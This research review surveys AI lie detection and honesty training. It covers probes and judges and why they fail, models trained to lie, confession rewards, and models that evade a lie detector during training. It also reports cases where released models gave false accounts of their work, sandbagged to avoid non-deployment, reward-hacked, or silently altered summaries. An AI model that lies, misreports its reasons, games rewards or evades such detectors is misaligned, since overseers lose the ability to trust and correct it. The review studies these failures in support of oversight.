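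The instructed lies came from 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. This trend is encouraging for larger models, but the researchers could test it only for instructed lies.

The detectors failed on trained lies partly because of their thresholds. The Apollo probe still ranked lies as more suspicious than honest answers fairly often (AUC 0.75), but it did little better than guessing when its threshold was based on routine requests. The Did-You-Lie probe also had an AUC of 0.75, and the method of asking unrelated questions had an AUC of 0.62.

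Suppose the Did-You-Lie probe flags 1% of honest answers, as its threshold was meant to ensure. A balanced accuracy of 0.65 then means it catches 31% of lies. Honest answers pass about 1.4 times as often as lies (99% versus 69%), so a pass raises the probability of honesty from 50% to 59%. At a balanced accuracy of 0.81, the median for instructed lies, a pass would raise it to 73%. A flag would be much stronger evidence of a lie than a pass is of honesty, but only if the probe also flags just 1% of honest answers to the questions under investigation.

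To find out whether the training or the type of lie caused the drop, the researchers gave an untrained Qwen model the instructions about the user's gender. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still scored about 0.5, so they failed to detect this type of lie with or without the training. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that the training made the lies harder for it to detect.

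The judge did best partly because the researchers had selected lies that left readable evidence in the model's reasoning. The judge also depends on models continuing to write their reasoning in a readable form. It scored only 0.53 when Llama 3.3 70B, which does not reason in writing before it answers, was instructed to lie.

Cooney and colleagues also corrected an earlier result for the Apollo probe. The original paper reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of harmless answers. But the published code set the threshold using the scores of individual words pooled across all the harmless answers, instead of first averaging the scores within each answer. With the threshold set as the paper described, the same probe caught 73.2% of the lies in the role-playing test. A detector's reported detection rate can therefore depend heavily on how researchers choose the threshold.

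### What the detectors respond to

Liars' Bench, an earlier collection that Kretschmar and others released in 2025, contains both instructed and trained lies. Cooney and colleagues report that methods like the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions performed near chance in many of its settings. However, it is harder to be sure what the models in Liars' Bench believed. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), which uses some of the collection's data, counts a reply as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and got a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right. This shows that the model knows the answer in another conversation, whereas Cooney and colleagues want evidence that it holds the belief while lying.

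Some of the labels in Liars' Bench may also be wrong. If the official answer to a question is wrong, a model that answers correctly is labelled as lying. In one setting, the user states a harmful purpose for asking about dangerous biology, which gives the model a reason to answer incorrectly. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check Llama's replies in this setting, it disputed the official answer for 13% of the replies labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. The checking model also makes mistakes, so these figures are only a rough guide.

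A detector may also learn the style of one kind of lie. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained models to recognise their own lies in half of the lie categories and tested them on the other half. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the categories used in training but reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking a model without this training. Detectors trained on other lies almost never recognised deliberate underperformance. GPT-5 had reviewed the labels and changed about a quarter of them, so some of the detectors' remaining errors may be due to wrong labels.

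*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing 15 characters, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. The researchers counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the model says in its ordinary role, even if the character would believe it. Many probes failed, especially when the true and false answers both followed the same instructions to play the character, so the probes could not use the instructions to tell them apart.

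The researchers then tested whether probes track truth or something that usually goes with it. In one test, the model is told to put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe rates the answers "(13)" and "[11]". A probe that rates "[11]" as more honest is tracking obedience. A second test made the false answer more likely than the true one, and a third gave the character a private false belief. Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. A new probe passed them all after training on simple facts and on answers that conflicted with instructions, but its designers already knew which weaknesses to fix. None of the tests separated truth from what a judge would believe.

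### Models trained to censor

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, used models that Chinese developers had already trained to censor subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs, so researchers did not have to train them to say false things. The models often refuse to discuss these subjects or make false claims about them, but sometimes answer correctly.

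The researchers tested two Qwen3 models on 90 questions. For the answer key, they collected more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model, GPT-4.1 mini, by asking it each question 20 times. They kept a fact only if it appeared at least three times and another model confirmed it.

When the researchers further trained the smaller censored model to be honest about unrelated subjects, the share of facts it revealed over ten answers rose from 26% to 73%. The training data contained none of those facts, which is good evidence that the model already knew them, though it doesn't show what the model believed during each false answer.

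The simplest detector was the censored model itself. When the researchers showed it one of its own answers as if another model had written it, it judged the answer's accuracy nearly as well as GPT-4.1 mini did. Asking it directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate or biased was less reliable, and the smaller model answered yes more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. Hopkins and colleagues also found that models were better at judging lies when the question was about another AI.

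Casademunt and colleagues suggest that lie detection may be surprisingly easy. Their result may depend on how the developers trained these models, which apparently learned to avoid certain statements but not to defend them when acting as a judge. By contrast, a trading assistant trained to sound believable could call "the shares looked cheap" accurate no matter who it was told had said it. The researchers also left out answers on which their measures of honesty disagreed, which made the task easier.

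The lies were also about documented facts, so an uncensored model could spot them without knowing anything about the censored model's beliefs. EleutherAI noted in a retrospective on a lie-detection contest that many of the lies were likewise claims a judge could check without understanding the model's goals. It is unclear how well a judge weaker than the model would detect lies about how to weigh evidence.

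### Liars that never enter the test

All these tests need evidence that the model believes something other than what it says, but finding that evidence is already a form of lie detection, a problem Cooney and colleagues call a circularity. Researchers can include only lying models that reveal their beliefs somewhere, whether in their written reasoning, in a neutral conversation or in the grammar of a French translation. A model that gives the same false answer everywhere looks sincere, so researchers would not count it as lying.

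Suppose 100 models lie, and 60 of them reveal in their reasoning that they believe otherwise. A detector catches 80% of those 60 and 10% of the other 40. A test that includes only the 60 would give a detection rate of 80%, but the rate across all 100 is 52%. Nobody can calculate the overall rate for real models, because the number of liars left out of the test is unknown.

The problem is worst for a detector that uses the same evidence as the researchers, such as the judge that reads the reasoning. Smith and colleagues point out that if every known lie comes with a written plan to deceive, a test cannot show whether a detector is picking up the deception or just the plan. The other three detectors use different evidence, so their scores are less directly biased. But a belief that is easy to find in the reasoning may also be easier to find in the activations, and Cooney and colleagues do not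 know how strongly the two are connected. Mislabelled lies would instead lower the scores.

Smith and colleagues think the most convincing evidence of deception is an action that contradicts what the system says it believes. This test works for the model that uses feminine word endings while denying that it knows the user's gender. It works less well for the trading assistant, because an AI would also buy shares before a merger if it thought they were cheap.

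A real liar might be harder to catch for other reasons too. Nobody trained the 13 organisms to evade the detectors. A capable model might also realise that researchers were testing a detector, deliberately lie clumsily during the test and lie more skilfully afterwards.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that detectors can be one of several tools for finding unwanted behaviour. For that use, it doesn't matter much if they respond to something that merely accompanies lying. The strong hope is that detectors can support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as at least a 95% probability that it does not believe it has a certain goal.

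For a pass to raise the probability that an answer is honest from 50% to 95%, honest answers must pass 19 times as often as lies (a likelihood ratio of 19). A detector that passes 99% of honest answers can therefore pass only about 5% of lies, which gives it a balanced accuracy of about 0.97. None of the three detectors that ignore written reasoning scored above 0.95 on any model, even for instructed lies. Cooney and colleagues conclude that the strong hope is well out of reach for now and the weak hope is plausible. They suggest combining probes with training that teaches models to confess, and testing detectors against models trained to evade them.

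### When the answer options create the lie

A test can also make an honest model look dishonest by giving it no honest answer to choose. Bronder (2026), in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, showed this with a text adventure in which a program, not a model, tracked what was true. The player, GLM-5.2, explored sites on a limited budget and could end the game by declaring its quest complete or unreachable. A real success ended the game automatically, so every declaration that the quest was complete was false.

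In 40 games with only those two verdicts, the model declared the quest complete 22 times and unreachable 16 times. Bronder then added a third verdict, "incomplete", and ran the same four game worlds ten times each. This time the model chose "incomplete" 28 times, declared the quest complete seven times, and never called it unreachable. It ran out of budget in the other five games. Bronder warns that the two sets of games took place at different times, so a change in the hosted model could have contributed to the difference.

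Many of the model's false verdicts may have been honest mistakes about what counted as success. In another set of games, Bronder added one sentence explaining what completes the quest, and false verdicts fell from 18 in 59 games to none in 58. With the added sentence, the model also spent more of its effort trying possible solutions, and only 10 games reached a verdict, compared with 43 without it.

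Recording the answers also introduced errors. In one game the player model wrote, "But I do not halt yet", and a second model, which translated its words into moves, recorded this as declaring the quest complete. The experiment used one player model in one invented world, so these effects may be larger or smaller in other tests.

Smith and colleagues found a similar problem in the dangerous-biology questions in Liars' Bench, which have since been revised. The user said a correct answer would help make a biological weapon and told the model to reply with a single letter, which left no room for a refusal. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the plan. A scorer who looked only at the letter would have recorded a lie, although the model had told the user what it was doing.

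## Experiments that train honesty on checkable questions and test it on others

Cooney and colleagues could score lie detectors only because they had evidence of what their models believed. Without such evidence, developers might train a model to be honest on questions they can check and hope that the honesty carries over to the rest. Researchers can test whether it does by choosing a category of question that experts can answer, keeping the experts' answers out of training, and then having the experts grade the trained model.

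### One hidden category, three models

In Christiano's French example, the hidden category is tone. The comparison works best with three copies of the same model. A "transfer" model trains on correct answers about grammar and definitions, but its answers about tone only have to be coherent. A "coherence-only" model trains without correct answers, and its answers in all three categories only have to be coherent. A "reference" model trains on correct answers in all three categories, which shows how well the model can do with nothing hidden. French speakers then grade all three models on new questions about tone.

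| Errors about tone | What they would suggest |
|---|---|
| Transfer model close to reference model, coherence-only model much worse | Honesty carries over from checkable questions |
| All three about the same | Coherence is enough, or the model was honest before any training |
| Transfer model no better than coherence-only model, reference model much better | Honesty does not carry over, or the reference model learned new facts about tone |

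In the hypothetical case from the 2021 discussion, the reference model gives coherent but wrong answers 10% of the time and the coherence-only model 17%. With 100 questions each, a standard statistical test would detect a real gap of this size only about 30% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time (80% power) at the 5% significance level, the number of questions each model must answer is

n = [1.96√(2 × 0.135 × 0.865) + 0.84√(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.17 × 0.83)]² / 0.07² ≈ 373.

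Here 0.135 is the average of the two error rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. Detecting a smaller gap, such as 10% against 13%, would take almost 1,800 questions per model. These figures account only for chance in the choice of questions. Two runs of the same training can also produce different models, so researchers would need several runs of each kind of training.

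Even a statistically clear gap could partly reflect ignorance. On 373 questions, the reference model would make about 37 coherent errors and the coherence-only model about 63. Some of the extra 26 may occur because the coherence-only model hasn't learned, for example, that "sentiments distingués" is a formality. The transfer model has a similar advantage over the coherence-only model, since correct answers about grammar teach some French that may help with tone.

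To separate ignorance from dishonesty, researchers would have to find out what the coherence-only model knew about each of those 26 sentences. They could have it continue the text. If it predicts a cold reply to a letter but describes the letter as warm, it probably knew the letter wasn't warm. Christiano also wanted to see how the gap changes with model size. A gap that closes as models grow would be more encouraging than a small gap in one model.

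### Admitting small errors, then large ones

In simpler experiments, researchers train a model to admit errors in one setting and test whether it admits something worse in another. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 385 school-level questions. Each question appeared once with a correct answer and once with a false one. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. The model was trained on both the answers and the replies, so it learned to give false answers as well as to admit them.

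For the test, the researchers gave the model tasks lasting 20 to 150 turns, with a secret goal that it was told to keep confidential. In one task, the model booked travel for visitors and had to choose only American Airlines flights, although they cost far more. When asked afterwards, the original GPT-4.1 never admitted to having a secret goal. The trained model nearly always did, and it made false admissions in at most 1% of the cases with no secret goal. Follow-up questions recovered 28% to 100% of the goal's details from the trained model, depending on the task, and none from the original.

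This result is impressive because school questions are very different from secret goals. But the model only had to repeat a secret written in its instructions, while the trading assistant would have to put a belief into words. Confessing also meant disobeying an instruction, and the training made the model less obedient in general. When a user's request conflicted with the developer's instructions, the model followed the developer 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this drop in obedience contributed to the confessions but was probably not the main cause.

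They also tested whether the admissions should match the facts or the model's beliefs, using very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in ten attempts out of ten, usually with the same wrong answer. Honesty about secret goals mostly failed to appear when they trained the model to call that answer false, in line with the answer key. Much of the honesty came back when they instead trained it to call the answer true, as it apparently believed.

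This result complicates the experiment with French. Training on correct answers trains honesty only where the model already believes those answers. If the experts know more than the model, their corrections may teach it to say things it doesn't believe because a judge wants to hear them, as the credibility-optimised policy does. Researchers would do better to train on questions the model can already answer.

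### Training needs lies to correct

Li and colleagues also trained a model only on the admissions, using false answers supplied to it. This model did not reveal any details of its secret goals on any task. The original GPT-4.1 already judged such answers correctly about 99% of the time, so the training had almost nothing to change. Training it only to give false answers reduced that figure to 72%. In the main experiment, the model was learning to be honest where it would otherwise often have been dishonest.

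Sam Marks, whose group at Anthropic ran a related study, concluded from results like this that honesty training carries over to new situations only if it includes cases where the model would otherwise have been dishonest. For example, a model that already says elephants are larger than mice does not become more honest by being trained to say so.

The related study, by Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, met this condition by training models to answer honestly when a prompt encouraged them to lie. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of recent papers, the study used 32 deliberately dishonest models, and the training raised their average honesty rate from 27% to 52%. Adding suitable prompts raised it to 65%. The average covers five settings unlike the training data. In three of them, the researchers trained a model to lie about a specific subject and then to be honest about unrelated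 ones, after which it lied less about the original subject.

The training did transfer, although on its own it still left the models honest only about half the time. Cooney and colleagues' doubts about whether models trained to lie disbelieve what they say may apply here too. One of the data files published with the study also contained only dishonest answers. The researchers believe that their own experiments used the right file, but anyone who repeated the work with the published file would have trained a model to be dishonest.

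Marks's condition is hard to meet for unverifiable questions, because developers can only correct lies they can find, and a credibility-optimised policy tells few lies where judges can check. The trading assistant already gives the right closing price, so training it to be honest about closing prices is like training it on elephants and mice. Developers could prompt it to lie about prices and then train it to stop, as Wang and colleagues did. But that training corrects a tendency to lie when prompted, and the assistant's false account of the merger has a different cause.

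Experiments that train models to be dishonest also suggest that such habits may not spread far beyond the trained behavior. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* reports that training models to contradict what they know had only a weak effect on unrelated kinds of dishonesty.

### A separate reward for confessing

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove the incentive to lie. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a report that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertain points. A second model scores the report only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats and then admits to cheating therefore keeps the reward for its answer and earns another for the admission.

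The judge of the report has no answer key, so the model could in principle deceive it too. Barak, Wu and colleagues argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026) that telling the truth is usually easier. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance. Cheating then earns more reward on average. Denying the trick in the report might also fool the judge 50% of the time. But the model can support an honest admission by pointing to the trick, and if the judge accepts such admissions more than 50% of the time, admitting the trick earns more reward than denying it.

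The same reasoning can favour lying when the judge has nothing to check. Suppose the judge would believe the trading assistant 40% of the time if it admitted buying the shares because of a merger it had inferred, and 90% of the time if it said "I gave my real reason". The lie would then earn the reward for honesty more than twice as often as the truth. OpenAI recognises that its method depends on whether a truthful account is easier to produce than a false one that satisfies the judge. ARC looked for a guarantee of something similar and did not find one.

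OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of all its answers. That would be about 9% of its misbehaviour if it misbehaved in half of its answers, but 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

In another experiment, the same weak model judged both the answers and the confessions. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge counted badly, and the model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence whatever its length. As training went on, the judge caught fewer of the wrong answers, but the model confessed to more of them, until it confessed nearly every time. This supports the argument about incentives, but the case is a favorable one, because even a poor judge can count the words in one sentence once the model has pointed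 to that sentence. Wu acknowledged the team had not rerun this experiment without confession training, so it is unclear how much of the honesty came from that training.

Marks doubted that the training had made the confessions more honest. GPT-5 Thinking confessed fairly well without it, and the training tasks gave the model no reason to lie in its confessions, so there was probably little dishonesty to correct. Marks at first suspected that the model had just learned what the judge rewarded, but largely dropped this idea after Wu explained that the tests used different tasks and gave the judge different instructions. Marks then thought it more likely that the model had become more thorough.

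OpenAI's review of the errors is consistent with that. The team found no confession that deliberately left something out, before or after training. Wu also noted that the judge used in training seemed to favor longer confessions, which contain more sentences that might count as an admission. Wu thought Marks could be right but honesty might have improved as well. A test in which the untrained model lies in its confessions would help settle whether it did.

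Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, it was more likely to say so plainly after the training, whereas before it had often said it was unsure. The results were worse on a test of deliberate underperformance, in which the model learns that it will not be deployed if it scores above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it was trying to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues regard these as borderline cases, but the model still left out its motive, the part of a confession that is hardest for a judge to check.

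### A second persona that reviews the first

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) trains a small set of extra weights to report on the model's answers. These weights stay off while the model answers, then switch on to review the answer and mark it "pass" or "fail". A stronger model writes the example reviews used in training, using information that a reader of the answer would lack, namely whether the answer came from a neutral prompt or from one designed to cause misbehaviour. Without this advantage, the extra weights could do well just by imitating an outside reviewer, much as ARC's human simulator imitates a person.

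The main test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned to exploit invented quirks in its reward and to deny doing so. One such quirk was a supposed preference for mentioning countries' populations.

| Reviewer | Exploiting answers failed | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model without the new persona | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, reading the answers | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
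| The new persona | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

Ordinary Llama is a fairer baseline for the 96% result than the near-zero figure in the paper's summary, because it shows how much a reader can tell from the text. Clean answers passed about 1.8 times as often as exploiting ones when ordinary Llama reviewed them, and about 28 times as often when the new persona did. The persona's written reviews often named the quirk, which is good evidence that it drew on knowledge inside the model. However, Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and reported the best of two to four prompts.

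They also held out whole topics. The average stayed at 96.0% when they removed everything related to exploiting rewards from the training data. In a separate test with a smaller model, accuracy was 93.9% on topics used in training and 90.6% on new ones, compared with 88.2% and 81.0% for an ordinary probe.

The exception was fabricated statistics, which the persona detected very badly unless it had been trained on examples of them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may make up a number without internally representing it as false, leaving no hidden knowledge to report. If so, this kind of training may work on a model that conceals what it knows but fail on one that generates claims without regard to whether they are true.

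It is also unclear whether the separate persona is necessary. Wang and colleagues tried training a marked part of the output to be honest while training the model to lie elsewhere in its answers to the same questions. The marked part contained the same lies as the rest of the output, and no version of the method did better than training the whole model to be more honest. A researcher from that study asked Dietz to repeat the split-personality experiment with ordinary follow-up questions and answers, which would show whether the persona helps.

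A model that has learned to report on itself may also report things that are not true. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested a reporting method that had been trained on models with known hidden behaviours. They applied it to models with new ones, such as switching to French after a secret code or adding a poisonous ingredient to fish recipes. Across seven behaviours, the rate of correct reports ranged from zero to 100%. Where the method failed, more than 95% of its reports described a different behaviour that the model didn't have.

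Kutsyk and Zieliński did better with a reporter trained separately for each model, using that model's own training data. It detected all seven behaviours and made about half as many false reports. An investigator who doesn't know the hidden behaviour in advance could still mistake a false report for a true one.

### Training against a lie detector

Developers could also use a lie detector during training. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), a detector read the original model's activations for each response and sent those it flagged as possible lies to a reliable but expensive reviewer. A cheaper reviewer, who was easier to fool, rated the rest. The model could therefore earn a high reward by being honest or by telling lies that the detector missed.

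Which of these the model learned depended on how it was trained. According to *Avoiding AI Deception*, an article about the experiments, models trained on their own responses were better able than models trained on fixed pairs of responses to discover that undetected lies earned high rewards. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, mainly to keep the writing fluent. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, the model deceived in about 95% of its responses without this penalty and about 25% with a strong one.

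In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, larger models had lower rates of undetected deception. With a detector set to catch 99% of the lies in the training data, the rate fell from 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. The detector must have caught less than 99% of the trained models' own lies, because otherwise undetected lies could have made up at most 1% of responses, even if every response was a lie. Either the models had learned to evade the detector, or their lies differed from the prewritten ones it had been trained to recognise.

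Detectors trained on other kinds of lies wrongly flagged more honest responses. When set to catch 90% of lies, a detector trained on the same kind of lies it was tested on wrongly flagged 0.3% of one Llama model's honest responses and 1.9% of a Qwen model's. Detectors trained on other datasets wrongly flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. Developers have no labelled lies about questions that nobody can check, so for those questions they would always have to use a detector trained on other kinds of lies.

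### Holding out a whole kind of truth

Many tests of transfer use new questions of the same kind as the training questions. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) trains models on five collections of questions and tests them on five others, but all ten contain factual questions. A model could do well on all ten and still bluff when asked about tone or motives.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) holds out much broader categories, including definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, although it trains probes and leaves the model unchanged. A probe trained on one kind of truth usually worked on the others, but it failed on sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Of the kinds tested, this is the most like the behaviour of a model optimised to seem credible. Probes trained on all the categories together did well, so the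 model represents something common to them, but finding it took labelled examples of every kind. Training a text predictor to be a chatbot also moved its representation of sycophantic lying further from those of the other kinds of truth.

Casademunt and colleagues trained censored models to be honest. Among experiments that train the model itself, theirs comes close to hiding a category of questions from training. But they did not train a second model only for coherence, and the hidden facts were of the same kind the models already discussed freely. The honesty training made one of their models slightly better at recognising its own false answers and did not help the other.

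Google researchers have trained something like the coherence-only model. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, they trained models to give the same answer whether or not the user had stated a mistaken opinion. The share of answers in which the model resisted the user's opinion rose from about 73% to 90%, with no loss of accuracy. They used the model's own answer to the question without the opinion as the training target, so if that answer was a bluff, the model would have learned to repeat it more firmly.

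As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have combined all the parts of this design: a hidden category, a model trained for correctness outside that category, another trained only for coherence, and experts to grade both. Three models answering 373 questions each would produce 1,119 answers, which a French speaker could grade in about 37 hours at two minutes per answer. Finding a suitable category would be harder than grading, because training data already includes honest human explanations of most subjects that experts can grade.

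## Evidence from released models

French speakers can grade answers about tone because researchers chose a subject that French speakers understand. Users of released models rarely have graders who can check the answers. A model may tell a user what it found in a search or why it chose an answer, but the user sees only what it writes. In a few cases, testers who could see more than a model's writing have caught it giving a believable but false account.

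### Three false accounts

While training Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had an automated auditor, another AI model, talk to early versions of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model reproduces one of these conversations. The auditor played a user and asked what the model would most like to look up, and the model searched for news about interpretability research. The auditor then made up search results, news stories in which Anthropic had shut down its interpretability team amid a scandal. According to the model's instructions, the user would not see the results. In its reply, the model left out the stories and wrote that, "looking at recent developments", the field was making progress.

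Anthropic found this out because it had the whole transcript, including the invented stories. A real user would have had no reason to doubt the reply.

The model may have believed what it wrote about the field. Anthropic examined its activations with a sparse autoencoder, which separated them into about three million features. Researchers label each feature by looking at the text that activates it. A feature for prompt injections, meaning text planted to manipulate a model, became active on the search results. The stories were fake, and the model apparently recognised this and fell back on what it already knew. Anthropic thinks it probably learned to do this from training to ignore prompt injections. The reply was misleading mainly because it implied that the search had found good news.

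Other active features had the labels "holding back one's true thoughts" and "fake explanations", which suggests that the model represented the omission as concealment. Such labels are only a rough guide, because another feature that Anthropic had labelled as fraud or deception also became active during harmless role-play. Anthropic searched a random sample of training transcripts for the "holding back" pattern and found several more cases. In one, the model ignored a planted instruction to write in capitals and didn't mention it. Anthropic saw no evidence that the habit had led to wider deception.

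Casademunt and colleagues cite this incident together with one that the research lab Transluce reported in April 2025. Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 and found that it often claimed to have run code, although it had no tool for doing so. When testers questioned these claims, the model defended them by inventing further details, such as that it had used its own laptop. The testers knew the claims were false because they knew which tools the model had. A possible cause, they suggested, is that o3 had no access to its own reasoning from earlier in the conversation, so when asked how it had reached an answer, it may have made up a plausible explanation.

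In 2024, OpenAI researchers asked o1-preview for a brownie recipe with online references. According to The Verge's *OpenAI’s new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving*, the model wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't open web addresses, but it didn't tell the user.

In each case, the testers had the search results, the list of tools or the reasoning, which an ordinary user would lack. The o1-preview case is the clearest evidence of a model withholding something it had worked out. The o3 case could equally be indifference to the truth, since the model may have had no belief about where its answer came from.

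### Summaries that change the source

The Claude incident was a single conversation, but *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar on a large scale, using 940 pairs of documents written in the style of a report on a major scientific study. The documents in each pair differed only in their central claim, which in one version agreed with what models generally believe and in the other contradicted it. The researchers asked models to summarise each document. A summary was correct if it matched the document, whether or not the claim was true.

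All the models summarised the contradicting documents less faithfully, by between 4 and 32 percentage points. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reported the claim faithfully, or with a clearly separate disclaimer, in 99% of summaries when it agreed with the claim and 67% when it didn't. There was almost no gap on subjects where models have no firm belief, such as political opinions.

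Readers can easily notice some of these failures, such as refusals, but not others, such as silently reversed claims. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to summarise 46.6% of documents on safety-related subjects that contradicted its beliefs, and silently reversed the claim in only 1.3%. The open model Tulu-3 70B silently reversed 6.2% of such claims before preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two responses, and 46.9% afterwards. Its share of faithful summaries fell from 90.9% to 36.3%. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the training data penalised summaries that repeated harmful claims, so the model learned to avoid repeating them.

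Asking a model to reason before it wrote did not reliably help, and for one large Llama model the gap grew from 26 to 41 points. When GPT-4o changed a claim, its reasoning typically discussed the structure and style of the summary and never mentioned that the claim was false, so a person reading the reasoning would have seen nothing wrong.

A model that corrects a false claim in a summary misinforms the reader about what the document said, even though it may leave them better informed about the world. That matters to a doctor who needs to know what a patient reported, or to an owner who asks the trading assistant what a broker's note said. The test used invented documents, and a model labeled the summaries. Many of the false claims were about subjects on which developers deliberately train models to be careful, so the rates for ordinary documents are probably lower.

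### Planting the reason for an answer

Researchers could score the summaries because they had written the documents. No later event can settle why a model gave an answer, but researchers can use the same approach to test its explanation, by planting a cause and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

In the usual version, researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one of the options. Suppose a model picks option C for 10 out of 100 questions without the hint and for 70 with it. About 10 of those 70 answers might have been C anyway, so the hint caused about 60 of them. If only 18 of the 70 explanations mention the hint, at least 42 leave out the real reason. The researchers know the cause because they added the hint themselves, and the comparison shows that it had an effect, so they do not need to understand how the model works or know what it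 believes.

In 2025, Chen and others at Anthropic ran this test on models that reason in writing before they answer. They used six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged using it only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

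The researchers also trained models in six settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer and following it earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. This is close to what Christiano feared, because the training rewarded the answer and gave the models no reason to explain where it came from.

These models are now old, and the exact rates depend on how the explanations are graded. An explanation might say "the professor suggests C, and this fits the evidence", and graders can disagree over whether that admits to using the hint. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves out hint tests for this reason, citing Young (2026). A model may also fail to mention a hint because it does not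 internally represent the hint as a reason, in which case the explanation is wrong but not a lie.

The trading assistant's owner could run a similar test by adding a false merger rumour to the assistant's news feed on some days. If the assistant bought shares much more often on those days but always said that they looked cheap, the owner would know that its explanations were unreliable. The test would fail if the assistant recognised that the rumour was planted, as Claude apparently did with the news stories. The owner would also learn little about the assistant's real reasons on other days, which might be much harder to put into words than a rumour.

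### Planting a thought

In a related experiment, reported in 2025, Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey planted the cause inside the model. He found the pattern of activations that represents a concept by comparing the activations for text with and without that concept, such as the same text in capital letters and in lower case. He then added the pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

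Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the models Lindsey tested, noticed and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the most effective injection strength and position. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. It often named the concept before writing anything related to it, so in those trials it could not have identified the concept by reading its own text.

Zero false reports in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The model was therefore at least six or seven times as likely to report an injected thought when there was one as when there wasn't. A denial was much less informative, because the model missed four out of five injections. If half of all trials had an injection, a denial would lower the probability of one only from 50% to about 44%.

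A second experiment is closer to asking a model for its reasons. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write that. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. But if he had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, it more often answered that the word was intended and gave a reason. The model's account therefore depended partly on its internal state, as an honest account should, but the reason was still invented, because Lindsey had inserted the word.

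These results show that a model can sometimes report on its own activations, which an honest model would need to do when it explains itself. But noticing one unusually strong concept is much simpler than reporting why it made a decision, and the results don't show that a model can do that.

### Training for a better faithfulness score

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without being faithful. Developers might therefore want to measure faithfulness, which they can do in several ways, and train for it.

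One score comes from inserting a mistake into the model's written reasoning and measuring how far the probability of its original answer falls. If the probability falls from 90% to 40%, the score is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and the answer seems to depend on the reasoning. If it stays at 90%, the score is 0, and the model may have reached the answer first and written the reasoning to justify it. Other scores come from cutting the reasoning short, replacing it with meaningless symbols or rewording it, although rewording should leave the answer unchanged. A different kind of score comes from removing the knowledge behind one reasoning step from the model and checking whether its answer changes.

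Sun and colleagues trained three small models to improve one score at a time. For each question, they sampled several pieces of reasoning and trained the model to favour the highest-scoring one. This usually raised the score they were training for, but the other scores based on altering the reasoning improved in only 45 of 72 comparisons on one set of questions and 51 of 72 on another, when chance would produce about 36. Training for the forgetting score carried over better to other scores. The scores based on altering the reasoning, and another that compares the question words that influence the reasoning with those that influence the answer, improved in 24 of 30 comparisons on the first set and 23 of 25 on the second.

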